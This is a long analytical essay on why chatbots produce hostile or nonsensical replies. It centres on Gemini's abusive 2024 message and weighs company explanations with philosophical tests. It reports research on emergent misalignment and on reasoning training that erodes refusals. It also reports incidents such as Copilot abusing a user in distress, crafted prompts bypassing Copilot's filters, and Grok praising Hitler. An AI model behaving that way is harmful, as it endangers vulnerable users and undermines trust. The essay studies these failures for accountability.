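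Rewards had the same effect as examples. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one area, and it gave significantly more misaligned answers to unrelated questions in many of the cases they tried. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written example, so training must be able to produce broad hostility fairly easily. Some of the trained models wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing another character, such as a "bad boy".

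Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This supports the view that the assistant is one trained character among many.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that explanation. Using each model as it was before the bad training, they measured how far its internal activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. The closer a test prompt was to that average, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew. This figure comes from the best-performing layer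 of each model, so it somewhat overstates the relationship, but other layers showed the same trend. When they instead told models to play an evil character, distance made no difference. They conclude that bad training is not the same as a complete change of character.

Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. A change in training can therefore affect distant subjects to different degrees.

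### How general the effect is

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including abuse and deception, on prompts outside the subject of the training. If r is how often a model misbehaved before training and r′ how often it did so afterwards, their measure is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of the models.

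| Model | All eight behaviours | Abusive content | Change in share of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.644 | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.311 | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.178 | −26.5 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.046 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.1 points |

The same procedure made one model abusive and left another almost unchanged, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8-27B's result may be due to the method, which adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its high score.

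The last column measures coherence, not harm. Qwen3-8B lost more coherence than Ministral but became much less abusive. Narrow training can therefore cause both confused text and intelligible abuse, to degrees that vary by model.

Training on insecure code, which started this line of research, had a weaker effect in Domingues and colleagues' experiment. Models trained on it scored 0.00 on average on the original eight test questions, although their answers became more discriminatory. This shows that bad training examples don't reliably produce a hostile model. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because Domingues and colleagues used different models and settings and trained each combination only once.

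It is also unclear how easily the damage can be repaired. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. At least in this model, the seemingly lasting protection came largely from the superficial difference in length.

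These experiments also use deliberately bad training data. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned before training or became slightly incoherent after it. A commercial chatbot's training data contains mistakes, but presumably mixed with far more good examples than these models received.

### Harmless training and weaker refusals

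Harmless training data can weaken safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (October 2025), Yong and Bach sent 313 clearly harmful requests to open models before and after further training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards, depending on the model.

The models could still recognise harm, since they labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked. Adding just 50 safety examples to one model's training brought its refusal rate above 95%. A developer who checked only whether the mathematics had improved would have missed the problem.

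Complying with harmful requests is a separate problem from producing abuse unprompted, so this result is relevant to Gemini only as evidence that ordinary, well-intentioned training can undo earlier safety training.

### A wrong answer in the training data

The cases so far produced intelligible text, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one closer to incoherence. During training, the model sometimes wavered between two answers to the same problem, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model calculated the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but kept writing 48. It wrote in capitals that it had typed 48 again, suggested that a demon had possessed it, derived 24 once more, and gave 48 as its final answer.

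The correct answer was 24, but the training data marked 48 as correct, so the model had earned a higher reward for the wrong number. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with this kind of error. It also found an internal feature that promotes the answer "48". The feature was active while the model was still reading the problem, before it had calculated anything, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

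The model may have wavered because the memorised answer raised the score of "48" while the calculation on the page raised the score of "24". If the two scores are about equal, sampling picks each number about half the time, and either one contradicts something the model has already written. Text about typing errors and possession is then a fairly natural continuation, since people write such things when they keep making the same mistake.

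Anthropic found the pattern by having another model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and flag the surprising ones. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary trial use and does not expect it to be common outside training. The episode resembles one in 2025 in which Gemini berated itself over a programming error, but it has a much better explanation.

The system card has a second example of odd replies that came from training. When Anthropic used a certain prompt format to ask an early training version of Claude Opus 4 about animal welfare, the model sometimes referred to instructions from a company called Jones Foods, though the conversation contained no such instructions. The company comes from a fictional scenario in published AI research, and Anthropic believes the model had trained on many of the transcripts released with that research. The reply would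 have looked like a non sequitur to a user.

Some strange replies don't come from a training error. Foreign words in an English conversation, for example, can come from faulty software or from a bad guess by a model that is running correctly. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. One replied in Russian to a distressed message about drinking vodka at three in the morning. Anthropic found signs of Russian in the model's internal activity well before the reply began, so the model had apparently inferred that the user was Russian. In Anthropic's 2025 server fault, a misconfiguration produced the stray Thai characters.

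### Whether training caused the Gemini message

Strange output can have a specific cause in training, and developers can sometimes find it. It is hard to say how often they can, because companies are more likely to publish investigations that succeed. The habits in these cases were also much easier to trace because they recurred. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins and Anthropic could compare many episodes of thrashing, while Google had only one known message.

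The kind of broad hostility that Betley and colleagues produced doesn't explain the Gemini message well. A model with that problem would be hostile in response to many kinds of questions, but Gemini gave Reddy nineteen polite replies, and few other people reported anything similar. A narrower effect is still possible. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which models passed standard tests but became misaligned when the prompt contained certain cues. If some bad training examples had looked like pasted quizzes with stray labels, Gemini might have become hostile mainly in conversations like Reddy's, but there is no public evidence that it was trained on any such examples.

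Google could investigate this with copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Engineers would give each copy Reddy's conversation and record the probability of the opening "This is for you, human". If the probability jumped between two stages, they would look for the cause in the examples and rewards used between them. If it was already high after pretraining and later training barely reduced it, a gap in the training would be a more likely cause than a harmful reward.

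## What a statement after an incident must show to explain it

If Google had traced the Gemini message to a stage of training or a fault in its software, the public could have learned this only from Google. The company instead offered its sentence about "non-sensical responses", which sounds like an explanation because it connects a strange event with something familiar. Philosophers have developed ways to tell whether such a statement explains anything, and these also apply to other companies' statements about their chatbots.

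### Opium's power to induce sleep

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud. The phrase has become a byword for failed explanations, and Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects the main complaints about it. The answer is circular if the power is only the fact that opium regularly puts people to sleep, and if the power is something separate inside the opium, the student has said nothing about what it is. Another complaint is that the phrase is only a placeholder for the causal explanation, which would describe how opium acts on the body.

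Taylor also points out that the student's answer has some content, because it directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. The answer explains more when two people are compared. If Laura took opium and Sarah did not, the drug's power helps to explain why Laura fell asleep sooner.

Google's sentence also names a tendency. As an answer to why Gemini wrote a nonsensical reply, "language models sometimes write nonsensical replies" mostly repeats the question. It is even weaker than the student's answer, because opium reliably causes sleep, while "can sometimes" fits any frequency above zero. It does suggest looking for the cause in the model rather than in Reddy, but Google did not commit to that, since it also told Fox Business that it could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply.

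### Five tests

A statement that explains an incident should do five things:

- Cause: it names something that happened or was present, and that is distinct from the reply itself.
- Contrast: it gives a reason why this reply came instead of the usual one.
- Removal: it implies that without the cause, the reply would not have come or would have been much less likely.
- Prediction: it implies where else the problem should appear, and where it should not.
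- Repair: the company's repair acts on the cause it has named.

These tests measure how much a statement would explain if it were true. A company could pass all five with an invented cause.

The contrast test comes from *Making a Difference*, where Lipton argues that many questions of the form "Why did this happen?" really mean "Why did this happen rather than that?" His example is a famine in India caused by both a drought and the government's failure to store food. The drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the failure to store food may explain why it struck India and not other countries.

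Lipton's rule is to look for a cause that is present where the event happened and has no counterpart where it did not. Suppose Smith, but not Jones, developed paresis, a form of paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones did not also have syphilis.

The obvious comparison for the Gemini message is with the nineteen ordinary replies in the same conversation. The model had presumably already learned from abusive text when it wrote those, and its software had presumably sampled their tokens at random too. Both may well be causes of the hostile reply, as oxygen is a cause of a fire, but they can't explain why only the twentieth reply was hostile. The explanation must involve something new, such as the blank lines in the last prompt or a server fault at that moment. If the question is why Reddy saw a message that a filter should have blocked,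 the answer must be about the filter.

Chance complicates this test. If the software draws a common token after one prompt and a rare token after an identical prompt, the two cases may not differ in any other way. A company can still explain why such draws happen as often as they do. For example, it could report the probability of the reply's opening words, or how often the model produced a hostile reply when engineers reran the conversation. The public would learn much more from either figure than from the phrase "can sometimes".

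### Changing the cause

Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) argues that explanatory relations are ones people could in principle use to change the outcome. The removal test applies this idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* puts it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability.

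The intervention has to change E only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both. Moving the needle by hand will not cause a storm. If an engineer deletes the stray labels from a chatbot's prompt and also starts a new chat, she cannot tell from a normal reply which change mattered.

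Because software samples a chatbot's replies, removing a cause usually changes a probability. Let p₁ be the chance of a hostile reply with the suspected cause present, and p₀ the chance with only that cause removed. The share of hostile replies that the removal would prevent is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In an invented example, bad replies occur at a rate of one in 1,000 with the suspected cause present (p₁) and one in 100,000 with it removed (p₀). Removing the cause prevents 99% of them, so the company has found nearly all of the problem. If p₀ is instead one in 2,000, the removal prevents only half. The test can also miss a real cause. If two faults would each have produced the reply alone, removing only one changes nothing, so the statement needs to name both.

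Woodward also expects an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which is the basis of the prediction test. The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a charged wire. The right law explains the strength of the field around a straight wire and also gives the strength if somebody bends the wire into a loop. The wire's colour does not belong in the explanation, because painting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

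Most causal claims hold only within limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a certain length. Similarly, blank lines might make one version of Gemini hostile in long conversations but have no effect on other versions. If a company states these limits, users can tell whether the problem is likely to affect them.

The repair should then follow from the cause. If blank lines caused the Gemini message, Google could clean up pasted text before the model reads it, or train the model on text with blank lines. A successful repair is weaker evidence for the cause than it may seem, because something else may have produced the improvement, just as patients in a drug trial may recover because of a placebo effect even if the drug does nothing. A company that changes several things at once, as OpenAI did to get rid of ChatGPT's goblins, also has trouble telling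 which change worked.

### Google's sentence, part by part

Google's statement to CBS News makes four claims, beginning with the general one that language models "can sometimes" respond nonsensically. This is true, and it corrects anybody who thought that such replies never happen. But it doesn't help a reader choose between possible causes. Suppose that a reader thinks malformed text is three times as likely as a hidden instruction to have caused the message. The general claim is certain to be true in both cases, so the odds after hearing it are

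(3 / 1) × (1 / 1) = 3 to 1

which is what they were before.

Google then says that the message "is an example of that". Classifying an event can explain it if events of that class have a common cause. A diagnosis of measles tells a patient with a rash a lot, because doctors know what causes measles, how it spreads and how long it usually lasts. Nonsensical responses have no single cause. Chatbots have produced them because of faulty calculations, self-reinforcing repetition and unfamiliar tokens, and Woolworths' chatbot Olive did so because an employee had written odd remarks for it to use.

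The claim that the message violated Google's policies compares the reply with a set of rules, and does not concern its cause.

That leaves the claim that Google had "taken action to prevent similar outputs". Whether the action was adequate depends on what Google counted as similar, and there are at least five possibilities:

| Meaning of "similar" | Possible action | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
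| The same wording | Block that text | The same abuse in other words |
| Any message urging the user to die | A stricter filter for such messages | Other kinds of abuse |
| Any unprompted abuse | Further training against it | Polite replies that ignore the question |
| Any abuse after a badly pasted quiz | Clean up pasted text, or train on it | Abuse in other kinds of conversation |
| Any reply that ignores the question | Train the model to answer the question | An answer with an insult attached |

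If another student had received a hostile message a week later, nobody outside Google could have known whether the action had failed, because Google might never have meant it to prevent messages of that kind.

The statement therefore fails the tests of cause, contrast, removal and prediction, and there is too little information to apply the repair test. Google's other statement, which called the incident "specific to this conversation", does slightly better because it implies a contrast with all other conversations and predicts that the problem should not appear in them. But it doesn't name a cause either.

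### In defence of the statement

Journalists needed a reply within days, but finding the cause of a single strange message can take much longer. Google may not have known the cause when it wrote to CBS, and it told Information Age that it was still investigating. A company in that position can reasonably confirm that the message was real, admit that it broke the rules and say that it has acted, without yet explaining the cause.

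The word "non-sensical" may also have been useful because it suggests a malfunction, which may frighten readers less than the idea that the message was the model's real opinion. Sumedha Reddy told CBS that she had not felt such panic in a long time and had wanted to throw all her devices out of the window. PC Gamer wrote that Gemini seemed to be "declaring an extended hatred of the human race".

This is a good defence of a first statement, but it doesn't make the statement an explanation. Google could have added a sentence saying that it did not yet know why Gemini had written the message. It could also have published the cause later, but does not appear to have done so.

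The family objected partly because the message could have harmed a vulnerable reader. This objection is compatible with Google's account of what happened, because a reply can be a malfunction and still be dangerous. It is an objection to the tone, since "non-sensical" can make a reply seem trivial.

Sumedha Reddy also objected to the comparison with other errors. People who understood the technology had said that "this kind of thing happens all the time", but she had never heard of anything "quite this malicious and seemingly directed to the reader". She was right that how often models produce nonsense in general is little guide to how often they produce messages like this one. Saying that models sometimes produce nonsense also does not explain much about why this message occurred.

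Her own guess was that "something slipped through the cracks". This is vague, but in one respect it is closer to an explanation than Google's sentence. CBS reported that, according to Google, Gemini has safety filters to prevent disrespectful or violent discussions. Her guess suggests that one of these filters failed, which would explain why the message reached her brother.

### Google on rocks and glue

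Google had published a much better explanation six months earlier. In May 2024 its search engine began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model. Some were absurd, including one that advised eating rocks. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously. A provider of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The search system found this page, and the Overview linked to it.

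This account gives a cause and explains why the error is less likely on most health questions, which have plenty of serious pages for the system to find. It also implies that errors should be more common on other rare questions where jokes outnumber serious answers. Google's repairs mostly fit this explanation. The company limited the use of satire, got better at detecting nonsensical questions that should not get an Overview, and restricted the use of posts by ordinary users, since a forum had been the source of advice to put glue on pizza.

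But the account is incomplete. Google doesn't report removing the satirical page and running the search again. It also says its ability to interpret satire needed improvement, which describes a tendency without explaining the mechanism. The company adds that it found a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. If "unique" means Google counted each wording once, a bad answer to a popular question would count the same as one that only one person saw.

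Google probably found the advice about rocks easier to explain than the Gemini message. An Overview links to its sources, so engineers could see where the advice came from, but Reddy's transcript contains no source for the abuse. Even so, when Google knew the cause of an embarrassing error, it was willing to publish a detailed account within a couple of weeks.

### "A user provoked it"

In February 2024, Microsoft investigated hostile replies from its chatbot Copilot. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis, because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, and then did it three more times. It then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. In another exchange, the data scientist Colin Fraser asked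 whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then wrote that perhaps he did not, and ended with a devil emoji.

Microsoft said that people had crafted a small number of prompts to bypass its safety systems, and that nobody would see such replies when using Copilot as intended. It strengthened its filters to detect and block these prompts. Its statement gives a cause and implies that crafted and ordinary prompts lead to different replies.

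Fraser denied that he had done anything "particularly sneaky or tricky". If he was right, Microsoft's prediction was wrong, because people in distress do ask chatbots whether they should go on living. Microsoft could reply that his conversation was not the intended use, but if it counts any prompt that produces abuse as unintended use, its claim is true by definition and doesn't predict what users will see.

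Even when a user really has provoked a reply, the provocation explains why the reply came when it did, but not why the safeguards failed to prevent it. Microsoft did not say which features of the prompts mattered, or why its training and filters had failed against them. The request about emojis may well have been a trap, but it did not ask for abuse. Perhaps Copilot's first emoji made the conversation read like one in which somebody is being cruel on purpose, and the model continued it in that style. This is only a guess, but Microsoft's statement would need this kind of detail to explain the reply.

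If somebody had engineered the Gemini message with a hidden instruction, that would explain why Reddy's conversation ended differently from other homework conversations. Google would still need to explain why the model followed the instruction and why its safety check did not block the reply.

### "An employee did it"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated posts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that users who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance got long passages on the killing of white farmers. These replies were intelligible but irrelevant, like the message to Reddy.

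xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. According to the statement in IT-Online, the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". This passes several of the tests. xAI named a cause that began at a known time, about 3:15 in the morning by Pacific time, and the off-topic replies came after it. The company restored the previous prompt. It also promised to publish its system prompts and to monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

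xAI did not say who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out. That matters for deciding who was to blame, but less for explaining the replies. The wording of the instruction matters more, because an instruction about one political topic does not by itself explain why Grok raised the topic under a picture of a dog. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt had got around xAI's review process. A full explanation would therefore also cover why one person could do this, and why nobody at xAI noticed before the replies reached the public.

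The Woolworths case was simpler because the employee's script explained the birthday remarks customers heard. Grok's model generated its own replies, and the employee's instruction was only one of the things that influenced them.

An earlier incident at xAI shows why the removal test is useful. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt contained instructions to keep it from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation. xAI attributed the change to an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and removed the instructions. But in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed again. The instructions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training.

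### xAI's instructions in July 2025

Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This time, xAI's explanation was far more specific. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on 7 July had mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions to the system, which stayed in use for 16 hours. To find the harmful instructions, the company ran "ablations", experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes.

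This is almost exactly the kind of intervention Woodward describes. xAI identified three passages as responsible. They instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these passages led Grok to put agreement with earlier posts in a thread ahead of responding responsibly, even when those posts contained hate speech.

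The statement therefore passes the tests of cause and contrast, and it implies that Grok should have been worst in threads that were already hateful. The details Engadget reproduces do not include the rate of extremist replies with and without each passage, so the size of each effect is unknown. Engadget also notes that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting. Copying a thread's tone would not explain those replies, unless the tone came from something in the thread that users did not think of as a prompt.

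Musk's explanations differed from xAI's. On 9 July he said that Grok had been too compliant to user prompts. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post he wrote three days later, in which he said that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (the underlying trained model). xAI blamed the prompt and not the model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

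Grok's new instructions and its training can both explain its response. Lipton writes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, although people normally cite only the spark. The new instructions were the spark here, since they explain why Grok changed on 7 July. But many models would probably not praise Hitler if told to be engaging and match the tone of a post. If so, the instructions do not explain why Grok responded so badly when another model might not have, and a full explanation would involve its training.

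In the revised prompt, xAI still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as it could support them with good evidence. This condition may make the new instruction much safer than the old one, but xAI would need to publish tests of both versions to show that.

On 15 July, xAI explained two further problems, both in the new Grok 4. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), a user who asked for Grok's surname could get "MechaHitler" because the model had no surname, searched the internet and found the viral meme. When a user asked what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Each explanation links one kind of question to a series of steps, so anyone with access to that version could have asked the questions and looked for the searches. The surname case also shows how one incident can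 help cause another, since the first had spread the name online.

### The statements side by side

The table applies the tests to these statements and to the two accounts of serving faults, OpenAI's from February 2024 and Anthropic's from 2025. "Implied" means that the statement has this consequence but the company did not report testing it.

| Statement | Cause | Contrast | Removal | Prediction | Repair fits the cause |
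|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Copilot, February 2024 | Crafted prompts | Partly | Implied | No such replies in normal use (disputed) | Partly |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024 | Faulty calculations on some chips | Yes | Implied | Only in certain configurations, not named | Yes |
| Google on AI Overviews, May 2024 | Satire and a lack of serious pages | Yes | Implied | Other rare questions | Yes |
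| Google on Gemini, November 2024 | None | No | No | No | Unknown |
| xAI on Grok, May 2025 | A changed system prompt | Partly | Implied | Only while the change was in use | Yes |
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Three outdated instructions | Yes | Tested, without published rates | Mainly in hateful threads | Mostly |
| Anthropic on Claude, 2025 | Three separate bugs | Yes | Tested for at least one bug | Particular models, servers and dates | Yes |

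The statements about AI Overviews, Claude and Grok's instructions explain their incidents best, and all of them concern problems that affected many replies. It would be unfair to expect as much evidence about a single message from Gemini. But Google needed only one case to rerun Reddy's conversation with the last prompt cleaned up, or to say that it had tried this and learned nothing.

Length is a poor guide to how much a statement explains. OpenAI's remark about faulty calculations in "certain GPU configurations" was short, but it let readers rule out many other causes. Google could have been equally brief about Gemini by saying, for example, that a formatting error in the last prompt made the model lose track of the conversation. If true, that explanation would give a cause and a contrast.

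### Asking the chatbot

Some people ask the chatbot itself for the cause. Members of a Reddit forum asked ChatGPT and Gemini what caused the 2024 message, and both used the word "glitch". A glitch is just an unexplained fault, so this answer is no better than the one about opium. In August 2026, some news reports treated a post by the Grok account as xAI's explanation for the chatbot's gibberish, although Grok may have generated the post.

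A chatbot can quote or summarise its system prompt and the conversation because it can read them, although it may make mistakes. It normally has to guess about its weights, sampling settings and the condition of the servers, unless it has some internal access to its own workings, which researchers would need to demonstrate separately.

Grok's replies in May 2025 included a description of its system prompt, which it might have been able to read. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, Grok said the prompt instructed it to accept claims of white genocide as real and to include this view "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain better than xAI's statement did why Grok raised the subject in replies about dogs and baseball. It is also consistent with xAI's admission that somebody had changed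 the prompt to produce a specific response. But the article warns that Grok's statements are unreliable. The model could have invented an instruction that fitted the off-topic replies already in the conversation.

Grok also wrote about the July incident, saying that a bug had let "deprecated code" turn it into an "unwitting echo for extremist posts". This closely follows xAI's statement. Since xAI had published that statement on X, which Grok can search, the reply adds no independent evidence. A chatbot's account can be correct simply because it repeats a correct account from the company.

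The way people ask also affects how models describe themselves. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and asked them about their past, work and fears. The models described pretraining as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal. The researchers then varied the therapist's manner and gave the models a standard anxiety questionnaire. Scores reached the range for moderate or severe anxiety in people in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with one who used the style of cognitive therapy, and none with a neutral therapist or one who set firm boundaries.

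Scores also depended on how the questions were presented. In one mode, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety when it received the questions one at a time, and 0 when it received them all at once. Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the questionnaires when given them whole, and then gave healthy answers. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

The themes of training, testing and constraint were more stable. They came back even when the researchers erased the earlier conversation, contradicted the model or moved the questions into a performance review. Forbidding certain words removed 93% of the explicit training terms, but the models expressed related ideas in other words. A stable account may still be inaccurate, since a model can repeat a story it has learned. Khadangi and colleagues describe a pattern in the models' output and make no claim about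 a particular internal state behind it. They also did not ask the models to explain a known error, so their results are only indirect evidence about how well a chatbot could do that.

In cases where researchers know more about the cause, the model's own explanation sometimes fits the evidence and sometimes doesn't. When Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 instead of 24, it suggested that a demon had possessed it, but Anthropic's evidence pointed to a memorised wrong answer. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues trained on bad answers wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character, which roughly matched a pattern the researchers had measured inside such models. In both cases, the researchers' measurements, not the model's remark, showed whether the explanation was accurate.

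Researchers could test a model's explanations directly by planting a known cause. They could add a hidden instruction to the system prompt in half of the conversations, produce the same odd reply in all of them, and ask the model why it wrote that reply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model cites a hidden instruction in 80% of the conversations that have one and 70% of those that don't. Its answer then raises the chance that there was an instruction only from 50% to 53%. If it cited an instruction in only 5% of the conversations without one, the same answer would raise the chance to 94%. To test whether the model can identify causes in its weights or settings, researchers would have to plant the cause there instead.

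They should also give each transcript, without the hidden instruction, to a different model and ask it to explain the reply. If this model names the cause just as often, the transcript is enough to infer the cause, and the original model's explanations are not evidence of special access to its own workings. The Reddit users who asked ChatGPT about Gemini's message made a rough version of this comparison, but PC Gamer printed only Gemini's answer.

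## Whether outsiders can check the explanation

Neither a chatbot nor its users have access to most of the records that would show why it wrote a reply. To check a company's explanation, someone has to examine those records or run the model again.

### The records behind one reply

To reconstruct a reply exactly, an investigator would need the following:

| Record | What it could show | Who has it |
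|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | What the user and the chatbot wrote | The user, the provider and anyone with a shared copy |
| The rest of the input, such as the system prompt and fetched material | Whether a hidden instruction or a stray document led to the reply | The provider |
| The model version | Which weights produced the probabilities | The provider (users may see only a product name) |
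| The temperature, top-p threshold and random seed | Whether sampling picked an unlikely token | The provider |
| The chips, serving software and batch | Whether a fault changed the scores | The provider, or a cloud company that runs the servers |
| The filter's scores and the unused drafts | Why the safety check passed the reply | The provider |

The random seed is the number a computer starts from when it generates "random" draws. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

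Outsiders have only the first of these records for the Gemini message, so they can't rule out a hidden instruction.

The provider has the other records only if its systems saved them. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, the European Commission wants providers to document their systems continuously. By the time a provider learns of an incident, the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten. Google has not said which records of Reddy's conversation it kept.

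Recording each token's probability when the software chooses it would help a lot. At two bytes per token, a 300-token reply would take 600 bytes, and a billion such replies a day would take 600 gigabytes, which a large provider could easily store. Engineers could then see, without running the model again, whether "This is for you, human" began with an improbable token.

### Why an exact rerun can fail

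At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same reply, but on nearly all services it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute its scores, so such differences can arise at many points.

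Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of the additions varies because the software divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, not because a chip's processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, as many engineers thought. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests twice, it computes exactly the same scores. But the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a user's scores can change slightly between a busy hour and a quiet one, although no text from other users enters the calculation. Unlike Anthropic's top-k bug, which also depended on batch size, this happens when the software works as its developers intended.

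The company measured the effect by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

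When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also slowed the system. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program, so providers can make replies repeatable if they accept slower processing.

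An investigator would also need matching GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can significantly change a model's replies. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Ordinary rounding is a poor explanation for the Gemini message. At a temperature of zero, it changes the chosen token only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. With random sampling, it does so only when the draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens. For example, if draws from 0 to 0.866 select "jelly" and the next ones select "banana", a draw of 0.8661 gives "banana", but a tiny increase in the score of "jelly" would change the result to "jelly". So even an engineer with the original seed might get a different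 reply.

Failing to reproduce the message word for word would therefore prove little. It would be much better to compare the probability the model assigns to the message's opening words, which should change only slightly from run to run.

### Retired versions and closed conversations

Outsiders could try a rougher test by pasting Reddy's twenty prompts into a new chat. But Gemini would write new answers to the first nineteen, so the conversation before the last prompt would differ from the original. A developer using an API can usually supply both sides of a conversation, which would restore all the visible text. The developer would still lack the app's system prompt, and the filters might be different.

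Both tests also require the version of Gemini that wrote the message. Once a provider retires a version, outsiders can test only its successors, which have different weights. If a later version answers the quiz politely, the developer may have fixed the problem, the new version may never have had it, or the original message may have been rare even for the old version. This difficulty doesn't arise with models whose weights are public, because anyone can keep a copy.

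When Google disabled the conversation, it removed another way for outsiders to test the explanation, since anyone who continued the conversation might have been working with the original hidden input. The loss was small, because that input would by then have included the hostile message. Google told Information Age that it acted "to protect our users while we continue to investigate", which is a good reason, and it could still keep a full copy for its engineers.

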